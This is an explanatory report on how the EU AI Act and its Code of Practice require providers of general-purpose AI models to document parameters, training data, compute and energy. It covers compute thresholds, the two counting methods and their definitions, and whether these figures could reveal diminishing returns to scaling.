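# Training compute, energy, data and parameter figures in the EU's documentation rules for general-purpose AI models

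## What are the EU documentation duties, and what do they have to do with AI scaling?

The Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and began to apply in stages. Much of it concerns finished products, such as software that screens job applicants, but Chapter V concerns the large models, like those behind chatbots, on which many such products run. Companies that offer these models in the EU must keep written records of each model's design, the data and computation used to train it, and the energy it consumed.

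Lawmakers wanted those records for supervision. The same numbers are also relevant to a debate about the pace of AI progress, specifically whether ever larger training runs still bring improvements in proportion to their cost.

### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them a little at a time so that the model gets better at predicting the next token, a piece of text that is often a short word or a fragment of a longer one. Developers measure training text in tokens rather than in words or pages.

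Each adjustment takes arithmetic, which is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A floating-point operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training compute is roughly the total number of FLOP used to train a model. The speed of a chip is a different quantity, measured in FLOP per second.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a small worked example. An unnamed language model has 3.8 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 3.3 trillion tokens. For many models of this type, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the estimate is

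6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

The same list includes a language model with only 600 million parameters, less than a sixth as many as the previous example, but training it took about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.7 times as much. By the same arithmetic, the smaller model must have been trained on far more text. The number of parameters alone is therefore a poor measure of how much computation went into training a model. The Commission prefers to use training compute partly because it combines the size of the model and the amount of data in one number, but concedes that compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

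### Which models and companies the rules cover

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different products. A company cannot easily check its own model against this definition, so the Commission, the EU's executive body, offers a rule of thumb in its guidelines. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or generate images or video from text. According to the Commission, this amount of compute is typical for a model with about one billion parameters trained on a large amount of data.

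The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech falls outside the definition because its task is narrow, even if it meets the rule's criteria by producing text and having taken 10^24 FLOP to train. A versatile model can meet the definition even if its training compute is below the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

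The duties fall on the provider, meaning the company or body that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. A company based in California or Hangzhou is a provider if it offers its model in the EU, whether as a download, through a cloud service or inside an app. A business that builds a product on somebody else's model is a downstream provider and does not take on the model provider's duties. A company that fine-tunes an existing model takes them on only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, it has to document only the change it made, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions about the guidelines.

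The Act exempts a provider from drawing up technical documentation and from supplying documentation to downstream providers if it releases a model under a free and open-source licence, makes no money from it, and publishes the model's parameters along with information on its architecture and usage. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

That exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which are general-purpose models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes such capabilities when cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. This count is somewhat broader, as it also includes compute used for work such as generating non-public synthetic data. The second threshold is a hundred times the first, and about 130 times the compute of the 3.8-billion-parameter model above. It also has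 a firmer legal basis, because it is in the Act itself, while the 10^23 figure comes from the guidelines.

A provider whose model reaches 10^25 FLOP, or who learns that it will, must notify the Commission within two weeks. The provider may then argue that the model lacks the most advanced capabilities despite its compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact warrant it. Providers of systemic-risk models must also, among other duties, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

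### The AI Office and the Code of Practice

Only the Commission can enforce Chapter V, and it does so through its AI Office. It supervises providers and can demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market and impose fines. A fine can reach 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Independent experts drafted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a separate document that the Commission received on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security contain practical measures for meeting the Act's requirements. The transparency chapter includes a form with fields for the required documentation. Signing the code is voluntary. The Arabic-language news site Arab 48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل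 اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

A company that declines to sign the Code must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. According to the guidelines, such a company may receive more requests for information because the AI Office will know less about how it works. The Commission may also give signatories some credit for their commitments when setting a fine. Signing matters less for the figures on compute, data and energy, because Annex XI of the Act sets the minimum contents of the technical documentation for every provider without an exemption, whether or not it signs.

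### When the duties apply

The documentation duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. During that year it worked with providers informally and promised to treat signatories who had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Its enforcement powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August 2026, and a legal briefing on Mondaq reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that month.

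Providers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models need documentation from the day they are placed on the market. Comparisons between successive generations of models may therefore lack complete records for the older ones until the later deadline. The Commission also accepts that part of the information about the training data is no longer available for some older models, but providers must disclose and justify such gaps.

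The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the first amendment to the Act, has been in force since 27 July 2026 and did not change the dates for general-purpose models. Press coverage often described the amendment as a delay, and it does postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems, which are products in sensitive areas such as recruitment, credit and medical devices. The lawmakers said they postponed these rules because technical standards for those systems were late and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. Neither reason concerns general-purpose models.

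The list of changes in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) does not change the clause that made Chapter V apply from 2 August 2025 or the one that gives older models until August 2027. It also does not amend Article 53, which sets out the documentation duty, or Annex XI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) likewise says that the provisions on general-purpose models "continue to apply as planned", and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), from late November, gives the same 2025 and 2026 dates.

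The Omnibus lets smaller companies use a simplified documentation form for high-risk systems, but this doesn't affect the records that model providers keep. The AI Office also gained powers to inspect premises and copy records, though only for certain AI systems, such as a chatbot from the same company that made the underlying model. For the models themselves, the Commission still relies on the powers in the original Act.

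One amendment affects the Code. The Commission's 2025 guidelines describe a power to approve a code of practice by a formal act, which would give it "general validity" throughout the EU. Lawmakers have since removed that power from Article 56(6). The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result, so the Code can no longer become mandatory by that route.

### The dispute about scaling

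For years, AI developers have improved their models largely by scaling, which means training models with more parameters on more data with more compute. Each generation has tended to cost more to train than the last. Some observers argue that the returns are shrinking, so that each further multiplication of compute yields a smaller improvement than the one before. Others reply that the gains continue, or that they now show up in harder tasks that older tests do not measure. Researchers have fitted formulas, known as scaling laws, that relate a model's inputs to its prediction error, but applying them to a commercial model requires knowing its inputs, which developers rarely publish. Suppose a company releases a model that does clearly better than its predecessor. If the company used twice the compute, the improvement would suggest that scaling still works well. If it used twenty times as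 much, the same improvement would suggest that scaling yields little. If compute stayed level, the improvement would be due to better methods or better data. An outsider who sees only the two models' test results cannot tell which of these happened.

The Act now requires providers to document parameters, training data, compute and energy use, among other things. Could those figures show whether larger training runs bring smaller gains?

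The AI Office does not receive these figures automatically. *Article 53*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces from the official text, requires a provider to draw up the technical documentation and keep it up to date "for the purpose of providing it, upon request, to the AI Office". Unless the AI Office asks, the documentation may never leave the company.

Providers share some information without a request, but not the full technical documentation. They must give downstream providers a separate, more limited set of documents and publish the summary of training content. For a systemic-risk model, the provider also has to notify the Commission that training compute has passed 10^25 FLOP, or soon will, and the AI Office expects the provider to report on its compliance unprompted.

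Even when the EU does receive a figure, it comes from the provider. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil-society groups, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, with several researchers and members of the European Parliament. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and they want the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute.

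## What exactly do Annex XI and the Form ask for?

Annex XI of the AI Act lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, but for most quantities it doesn't specify how to measure or round them. The Model Documentation Form (the Form), which comes with the transparency chapter of the Code of Practice, divides the list into separate fields and sets a unit and a minimum precision for the numerical ones. Signatories of the Code have committed to recording all the information the Form requires, although they may lay it out differently. For other providers, only the Act and its annexes are binding.

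### The wording of Annex XI

Section 1 of the annex applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model without an exemption. In the text of the Act that the Council of the European Union published in 2024, these entries bear on scaling:

- "the architecture and number of parameters"
- information on the data used for training, testing and validation, including the number of data points
- the computational resources used to train the model, for example the number of floating-point operations, along with the training time and other relevant details
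- the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model"

Other entries include the model's intended tasks, its licence, the reasons for key design choices, and how the provider obtained and cleaned its data.

All the entries on scaling leave room for interpretation. The "number of parameters" could mean every parameter in the model or only those it uses at any one time. A data point could be a token, a document or an image. FLOP are given only as an example of a measure of computational resources, so a provider might argue that chip-hours are also acceptable. The energy consumption "of the model" could include the electricity used to answer people's questions after release. If the provider does not know the energy consumption, it may base the figure on the computational resources.

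The opening sentence of Section 1 adds another uncertainty. The documentation must contain "at least" the listed information, but only "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". The minimum can therefore vary between models, and the annex does not specify by how much. Presumably the developer of a small model can describe its training process more briefly than the developer of a very large one. The qualifier seems less likely to excuse a provider from giving a parameter count or compute estimate at all, since each takes a single line and they are the most direct evidence of the model's size. The Form has no shorter version for small models, so signatories have less room to rely on the qualifier.

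The Commission must also consider these quantities when it decides whether to designate a model as a systemic-risk model. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, and training compute, which the Commission may judge from the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. Benchmark results and the number of users are also criteria. The Act therefore treats training inputs as rough signs of a model's capabilities and impact, which is less demanding than measuring how much each extra unit of input improved the model.

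### The figures and their recipients

The final Form is an appendix to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* by Oliver and Bommasani (2025). Tick boxes beside each field show whether the information is for the AI Office, for national competent authorities (the member states' AI regulators) or for downstream providers. Downstream providers should receive their part without having to ask, but the authorities receive theirs only when the AI Office requests it, for itself or for a national regulator.

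The table shows the numerical fields relevant to scaling. All precisions are minimums, and "figures" means significant figures.

| Field | Unit | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total model size | Parameters | Two figures | One of eight ranges | One of eight ranges |
| Size of the training, testing and validation data, each given separately | Data points, such as tokens, documents, images or hours of video | Two figures | One figure | Nothing |
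| Training time | Wall-clock days | One figure | A range: under 1 month, 1–3 months, 3–6 months or over 6 months | Nothing |
| Hardware time | Hardware days for each type of chip | One figure | Nothing | Nothing |
| Training compute | FLOP | Two figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Energy used for training | Megawatt-hours | Two figures, or "N/A" | Two figures, or "N/A" | Nothing |
| Benchmarked compute for inference | FLOP for a task that the provider describes | Two figures | Two figures | Nothing |

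Rounding to two significant figures changes a number by no more than about 5%, which is small compared with the uncertainty in many compute estimates. One significant figure is much coarser, so an entry of 1 × 10^5 hardware days could stand for anything from 95,000 to nearly 150,000. An order of magnitude is coarser still. A national regulator would see the Form's example of 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP as 10^25, the same figure it would see for a model trained with half as much compute.

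The parameter ranges are 1–500 million, 500 million–5 billion, 5–15 billion, 15–50 billion, 50–100 billion, 100–500 billion, 500 billion–1 trillion, and over 1 trillion. Because the top range has no upper limit, a downstream provider cannot tell a model with 1.1 trillion parameters from one with 5 trillion. Annex XII, which lists what downstream providers must receive, uses the same words as Annex XI, "architecture and number of parameters", but under the Form a range is enough. Annex XII does not mention the number of data points, training compute or energy, so the blanks in the last column of the table follow from the Act itself.

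A hardware day is one chip in use for one day, so 1,000 chips running for 100 days make 100,000 hardware days. The Form counts each chip type separately, and its example lists 4 × 10^5 days on Nvidia A100 chips and 2 × 10^5 days on the newer H100. A combined total would be hard to interpret because an H100 can do considerably more arithmetic in a day. Providers must also describe the period they measured, but the Form does not prescribe one, so one company could count only its main training run while another could include months of later adjustments.

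### Energy and inference

On the Form, the provider records the energy used for training in megawatt-hours. For inference, which means running the finished model, the provider records the amount of computation instead. According to a footnote, both belong to the "energy consumption of the model" in Annex XI, but energy use during inference depends on more than the model. The same model can use more or less electricity depending on the chips and the data centre. For inference, the provider therefore records only the number of operations, which is the part that depends on the model.

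To produce that number, the provider measures or estimates the computation for a specific task and describes both the task and the hardware. The Form's example is generating 100,000 tokens on 64 A100 chips. Each provider chooses its own task, so two providers' raw figures are not comparable if one measured a short text and the other a long one.

If a provider cannot estimate training energy because a compute or hardware supplier has not given it critical information, it may enter "N/A" but must state what type of information it lacks. This could happen to a company that rents its chips from a cloud service. The option should rarely be necessary, because the Form also accepts an estimate based on the computational resources, and a provider normally knows which chips it rented and for how long.

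National regulators and the AI Office both receive a model's training energy to two significant figures, but its training compute only to roughly the nearest power of ten.

For now, the Form lets providers choose their own method for calculating compute and energy, but they must describe it. Article 53(5) of the Act empowers the Commission to set measurement and calculation methods through a delegated act, which is a binding supplement to the law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* kept this power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council objects.

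Technical standards could also make the energy figures more uniform. The Commission has requested standards on the energy-efficient development of general-purpose models, but in July 2026 *Energy and resource efficiency*, a web page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, still listed them as undelivered. The regulator concluded that the detailed requirements for documenting energy and resource efficiency had not yet been defined. Until they are, two providers' energy figures may differ partly because one included cooling and the other counted only the chips.

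### The descriptive fields

Most of the remaining fields call for text, dates or ticked boxes. Where the Form recommends a length, the table gives it in words.

| Recipients | Fields |
|---|---|
| AI Office, national authorities and downstream providers | Names of the provider and the model; dates of first release and EU release; any existing model that the provider modified; architecture (20); types of input and output; acceptable use policy; intended uses (200); suitable AI systems (300); types and provenance of data; data processing (300) |
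| AI Office and national authorities | Evidence of the model's authenticity; model design (100); training process (400); reasons for design choices in training (200); how the provider obtained and selected data (300); scope of the data (200); measures to detect unsuitable sources (400) and biases (200); methods used to measure compute and energy; licence; distribution channels in the EU |
| AI Office and downstream providers | Maximum input size; other available assets, such as training code or data |
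| Downstream providers only | Maximum output size; technical means of integration (100); required hardware (100) and software (100); category of licence; distribution channels open to them |

The 400-word account of the training process matters most for scaling, because it can include information that has no field of its own. In the entry on provenance, a provider ticks boxes for web crawling, user data, synthetic data and other sources, but does not say how much of the training data came from each. A model trained on a little synthetic text can therefore have the same ticks as one trained mostly on synthetic text.

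### Missing fields

The Form does not ask for the number of active parameters, which are those used to process a given token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. The active parameters may then be a small fraction of the total, which makes the total a poor guide to how much computation each token needs.

There is also no field for the number of passes over the training data, known as epochs. The entry for data points covers the size of the data, so a company that trained a model twice on 10 trillion tokens could reasonably enter 10 trillion, although the model processed 20 trillion. The fillable *Model Documentation Form* (2025) includes a sample description of a training process with one epoch of pre-training, followed by 10 epochs on human preference data. A provider that followed the sample closely would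 record its epochs, but the instructions do not require this.

Developers usually begin with pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. They then train it further, for instance to give answers that people prefer or to solve problems step by step. The provider describes these stages in words but, as the sample also shows, enters only one number for training compute and one for energy. If a new model took twice the compute of the last one, its Form would not show which stage accounted for the increase.

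Scaling laws usually predict a model's loss, its average prediction error on text, and the Form has no field for that either. The sample mentions "cross-entropy loss" only as the quantity that training reduces, without giving a final value. The Form also has no fields for learning curves, which show how performance changed during training, or for failed and abandoned runs. A signatory could include any of these in its free-text answers, and the AI Office can request information beyond the Form's fields if it needs it for its tasks.

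For models without systemic risk, the Form has no place for test results, although Article 53 requires the technical documentation to include the model's testing process and "the results of its evaluation". Section 1 of Annex XI does not repeat this requirement, and the Form follows the annex. Providers must still document their evaluations, but they get no guidance on which results to record or how.

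### How the fields changed during drafting

Some of these gaps appeared only during drafting. The first proposal dates from 14 November 2024 and the final chapter from 10 July 2025, according to *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), an entry in AGORA's collection of AI policy documents. There were two drafts in between. *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) lists the required information in a long table without specifying how precise it must be. The Form first appeared in March 2025, in Oliver and Bommasani's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

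| Subject | Second draft | Third draft | Final Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Total and active | Total, as a number and as a range | As in the third draft |
| Data | Data points, with the share from each source | Data points to two figures, without shares | The same, plus a coarser version for national authorities |
| Time and hardware | Days, hardware hours, and number and type of chips | Days, and hardware days by chip type | The same, plus time ranges for national authorities |
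| Training compute | Number of operations | Number of operations to two figures, with the method | The same, plus the order of magnitude for national authorities |
| Inference compute | A fixed task, such as generating 1,000 words | A task that the provider describes, to two figures | As in the third draft |
| Energy | Megawatt-hours, energy mix, emissions, and the hardware's owner and location | Megawatt-hours to two figures, with the method | The same, with "N/A" allowed |
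| Test results | All tests and results | Evaluations of systemic-risk models | No field |

Dropping the number of active parameters is probably the most damaging change for studying scaling. Under the second draft, even downstream providers would have received that number, together with the exact total. The introductory note to the third draft presents the new Form as a way to make compliance easier, but gives no reason for dropping the field. Removing the share of data from each source also makes scaling harder to study, because comparing two models by token count assumes that their tokens are of roughly similar value. The energy mix and emissions would have shown the environmental impact of training, but would have added little to a study of scaling. Losing the number of chips also matters less, because hardware days were kept.

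The third draft also improved on the second, which had asked for compute and data figures without stating how exact they should be, so a provider could have rounded heavily. The second draft had asked for the method behind the energy estimate but not the method behind the compute figure. The final version doubled the recommended length of the training process description from 200 to 400 words.

The final chapter shortened the period for keeping old documentation. Under the third draft, signatories would have kept earlier versions until 10 years after the model's withdrawal from the market. Under the final chapter, the 10 years start when the model enters the market. If a company sells a model for four years, it can discard the earlier versions four years sooner than under the draft.

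### Extra documentation for systemic-risk models

Section 2 of Annex XI, which applies only to systemic-risk models, explicitly requires evaluation results. The provider must also describe its evaluation strategies in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and how it identified the model's limitations. It can use publicly available tests or other methods. Where applicable, it must also describe adversarial testing (in which people deliberately try to make the model behave badly), adaptations such as fine-tuning, and how the system's software components fit together.

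In the third draft, these items had their own block at the end of the Form. The final Code places them under Measure 10.1 of its safety and security chapter, so a completed Form contains no evaluation results, even for the largest models. To compare what went into a model with how well it performs, the AI Office needs both the Form and the Measure 10.1 documentation.

The annex does not name any tests that every provider must run. A company could use one benchmark for this year's model and a harder one for the next, perhaps because the old one no longer separates strong models from weak ones. The documentation for both models would be complete, but their scores would not be directly comparable.

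### The open-source exemption

The open-source exemption in Article 53(2) depends partly on the licence, which must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model. Letting people download the weights (the numbers a model learns during training) is therefore not enough. A licence that forbids certain uses would probably not qualify, and the Form lists such licences separately from free and open-source ones.

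These rules do not require an exempt provider to record its number of tokens, training time, training compute or energy consumption. Outsiders can count the parameters from the published weights, and the architecture usually shows how many are active for each token, which is more than the Form would record. They cannot work out the amount of training data or compute from the weights, so they depend on what the developer chooses to publish.

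The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so a developer that releases open models in several sizes may have to document only the largest, if that is the only one with systemic risk. Anyone comparing the models would then have a full set of official figures for only one of them.

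## How is training compute counted?

The Form lets providers choose how to calculate training compute. The most detailed official advice is an annex to the guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Commission wrote the annex to help providers check whether a model has passed a compute threshold, and a model far from any threshold needs only a rough estimate. Comparing two models is harder because both providers must have counted the same things.

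A provider can calculate training compute from the chips (how many there were, how long they ran and how fast they worked) or from the model (how many parameters it has and how many tokens it processed). The annex gives a formula for each approach, and the Commission also accepts other methods.

### Counting from the hardware

The hardware formula is

C = N × L × H × U.

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and L is the time they ran, in seconds. H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U is utilisation, the average share of that peak speed the chips reached. If the number of chips changed during training, the provider applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

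One of the Commission's examples, Model H, is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. Chip-hours already combine N and L, so multiplying by 3,600 gives 1.33 × 10^9 chip-seconds. The Commission uses a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes that utilisation was 50%:

1.33 × 10^9 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The annex has 6.5 × 10^23, presumably because of rounding.

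Chip-hours and peak speeds are fairly easy to establish, but utilisation is not. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for another calculation to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an external study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, puts utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%. With the same chip-hours, training Model H would have taken 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP at 20% utilisation and 7.9 × 10^23 at 60%. The company that trained a model can measure utilisation, but outsiders usually have to assume a value, as the Commission did here.

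A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits it uses to store each number. Halving the bits typically doubles the operations per second, so a provider that looks up the peak speed for the wrong number format could get a compute estimate that is off by a factor of two. The Commission counts operations in all formats equally.

### Counting from the architecture

The second method multiplies the number of full passes made during training by the number of operations in each pass. A full pass has two parts. In the forward pass the model makes its predictions, and in the backward pass the training software works out how each parameter should change. For each token, the forward pass takes about two operations per parameter and the backward pass about four, which gives

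C ≈ 6 × P × D.

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, including repeats. Model A in the annex is the 3.8-billion-parameter model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its forward passes took about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP and its backward passes about 5.0 × 10^22, for a total of 7.5 × 10^22.

The Commission offers this formula for dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. For mixture-of-experts models, Erben and colleagues set P to the number of active parameters. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the others in the same text, which grows with the length of the text. This omission is usually small. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. But only about 5% of that model's training involved very long texts, and Erben and colleagues recommend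 the detailed calculation for models trained mainly on texts of more than 100,000 tokens.

For 23 models whose developers had published enough information to use both methods, the two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. The hardware method counts everything that ran on the company's own chips, but it can't separate the computation by purpose, and it misses work done on another company's model through an online service. The architecture method can assign operations to each stage of training, but it requires details that companies prefer to keep secret.

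Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation. They also recommend that providers report both estimates and that regulators average them. The study's main text recommends the geometric mean and its annex the harmonic mean, but the two are nearly the same when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4. The Commission did not adopt the proposal, so a provider can use a single method.

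### Two definitions of training compute

For a model without systemic risk, the European Commission defines training compute as the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". This narrow count includes the forward and backward passes of pre-training and of any later fine-tuning.

For a systemic-risk model, training compute means cumulative training compute. As a general rule, the provider should include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. The Act's recitals list pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Providers also need the cumulative count to determine whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP.

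Putting both kinds of model on one chart could create an artificial step. Suppose a company generates private synthetic data for all its models, and this always adds 30% to the compute used for parameter updates. One model uses 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP for updates. Its cumulative count is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, so its training compute under the guidelines is 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A slightly larger model uses 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP for updates. Its cumulative count is 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP, which makes it a systemic-risk model, so its training compute is the full 1.01 × 10^25 FLOP.

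The company used less than 3% more compute for the larger model, but the official figures differ by a third. The two models would probably perform almost equally well, so a reader of the chart might conclude that returns to scale fall sharply just above 10^25 FLOP.

The size of the step depends on how much extra work the cumulative count includes, and it could be close to zero for a model with no private synthetic data. The step may also occur above or below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, which brings it under the cumulative definition, or accept a provider's argument that a larger model does not have systemic risk. It can also change the threshold by delegated act. Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 FLOP, which would also move the step.

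### Does the Form have to follow these definitions?

Providers do not strictly have to use either of the Commission's definitions when they fill in the Form. The Commission introduces both with the words "in these guidelines", and the guidelines are not binding. The Form asks for a number of FLOP and a description of the method, so the provider of an ordinary model could enter its cumulative count if it described what it had included.

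A company with a systemic-risk model has less reason to depart from the guidelines. When it notifies the Commission that the model has reached 10^25 FLOP, it must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate. If it entered a smaller, narrow count on the Form, the AI Office would have two different figures for one model.

Most providers will probably follow the guidelines, since the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Even so, anyone comparing completed Forms would have to read the descriptions of the method before using the numbers. The simplest way to avoid this would be to obtain the narrow count for every model, including those with systemic risk. A provider that used the architecture method could produce that number easily, but one that added up all its chip-hours might struggle to separate the compute used for parameter updates from the rest.

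### What the cumulative count includes

The table lists the Commission's examples. In the last column, "looks expensive" means that a model's official compute figure is high for its performance, compared with a model whose developer worked differently.

| Activity | Include? | Effect on a comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Generating non-public synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | The model looks expensive beside one trained on human-written text |
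| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | The model looks cheap beside one trained on similar private data |
| Training weights that the provider later merges or uses as a starting point | Yes | A merged model may look expensive, since merging usually adds less capability than compute |
| Training a parent model for distillation | No | The distilled model looks cheap |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No | A model that relied on them looks slightly cheap |
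| Exploratory research and failed experiments in synthetic data generation | No | A model that benefited from years of research looks cheap |
| Evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) | No | Almost none, because this work does not improve the model |
| Recalculating intermediate results to save memory | No | None, unless a provider includes it by mistake |

Synthetic data can add a great deal to the compute count. A model generating text by itself uses roughly one forward pass per token, or two operations per parameter. Training a model of the same size on that token takes six. In the Commission's example, the provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, so producing each token it keeps takes 20 operations per parameter. The cumulative count is therefore 26, while the narrow count would include only the six used in training.

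A company can leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data are public. The Commission allows this because public synthetic text may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. But a company could therefore lower its official compute figure by publishing a synthetic dataset, without changing the model.

Erben and colleagues would have excluded all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They compare this data to human-written data, which a company can store and use again for other models. They also don't want the count to favour companies that buy data over those that generate it. They acknowledge that the Act's recitals explicitly mention synthetic data generation, and the Commission followed the recitals.

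Distillation means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, called the parent or teacher. The provider doesn't count the compute used to train the parent, even though much of the smaller model's ability may come from the parent. If a company uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train a parent that it never releases and 10^24 to train the smaller model it sells, it has to count only the 10^24 for the smaller model, plus the compute used to generate any private text the parent produced for it. Another company that trained a model of the same size from scratch with 10^24 FLOP would have the same figure, but its model would probably be weaker.

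The Commission's wording on merged models seems to require adding up the compute used to produce all the weights involved. Erben and colleagues point out that this can overstate the total. They would count a shared starting model only once, and for a mixture-of-experts model assembled from existing models, they would use the compute of the largest one. Under their rule, combining ten models trained with 10^25 FLOP each would give a model with 10^25 FLOP, rather than the 10^26 FLOP given by addition.

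Excluding exploratory research makes sense for a threshold, because nobody could say how much of a company's past research belongs to one model. But the exclusion also leaves out the compute used to find better training methods. A new model may outperform an older one with the same recorded compute because the company ran thousands of experiments in between, and neither figure would include them.

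Recalculation matters mainly for the hardware method. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recalculate them. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the work from six to eight operations per parameter. A provider whose utilisation figure included this work would overstate its training compute by up to a third.

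These inclusions and exclusions distort a comparison only if their share of the compute differs between models. If private synthetic data add 20% to the count for every model in a series, a model trained with four times the compute of another still shows four times the compute. But if the share rises from 5% in the oldest model to 50% in the newest, the cumulative count will show faster growth in compute than the narrow count, and the same improvement in performance will look less impressive.

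### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Developers use this method to train models to solve problems step by step. The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, so a provider has to apply the general rules to each part of the process.

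| Part of the process | Narrow count | Cumulative count |
|---|---|---|
| Updating the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Generating the attempts, including those it discards | Unclear | Yes, as non-public synthetic data |
| Running a reward model to score them | Unclear | Probably, since this contributes to capabilities |
| Training the reward model | No | No |

It is unclear whether generating attempts contributes "directly" to parameter updates. The model would have nothing to learn from without the attempts, but generating them doesn't itself change any parameters. Erben and colleagues propose a similar test based on parameter updates and would include the attempts, because they depend on the model's current state and have little value for training a different model. A provider of an ordinary model could reasonably read the Commission's words more narrowly.

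Generation takes two operations per parameter for each token, and the update takes six. If a company trains on every attempt, leaving out generation lowers the count by a quarter. If it trains on only one attempt in eight, generation takes 16 operations for every six in the update, and leaving it out lowers the count by almost three-quarters.

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program trained entirely on games against itself, is a more extreme case. It is not a general-purpose model, but the study uses it to test the counting rules. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the program searched through many possible continuations. Training on that move took about 10^11 FLOP. A count that included only the training updates would therefore leave out more than 99% of the computation.

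This matters more for language models when companies devote more compute to reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model, on example answers took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from early 2025, they cite an estimate that about 20% of the total compute was used after pre-training. If that share keeps growing, leaving out generation would increasingly understate the compute used to train newer models.

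Some later stages of training take so little compute that they barely affect either count. In one example from the study, the research institute AI2 trained its Tülu 405B model on pairs of better and worse answers. For each token, this took six operations per parameter in the model being trained and two in a frozen reference copy. With 405 billion parameters and about 150 million tokens, that comes to roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, tens of thousands of times less than the original training run. The model's average benchmark score still rose from 58.2 to 61.2.

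### The 30% margin

A provider's estimate of training compute must, in the provider's best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the number it reports. The European Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, particularly before training is complete. Providers should also document their assumptions and the estimate's uncertainties.

A report of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP can therefore mean anything between 7.0 × 10^24 and 1.3 × 10^25, which is much less precise than the two significant figures on the Form suggest. If one model's reported figure is twice another's, the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.1 to 3.7. Errors of this size would also make any trend line fitted to the figures less precise.

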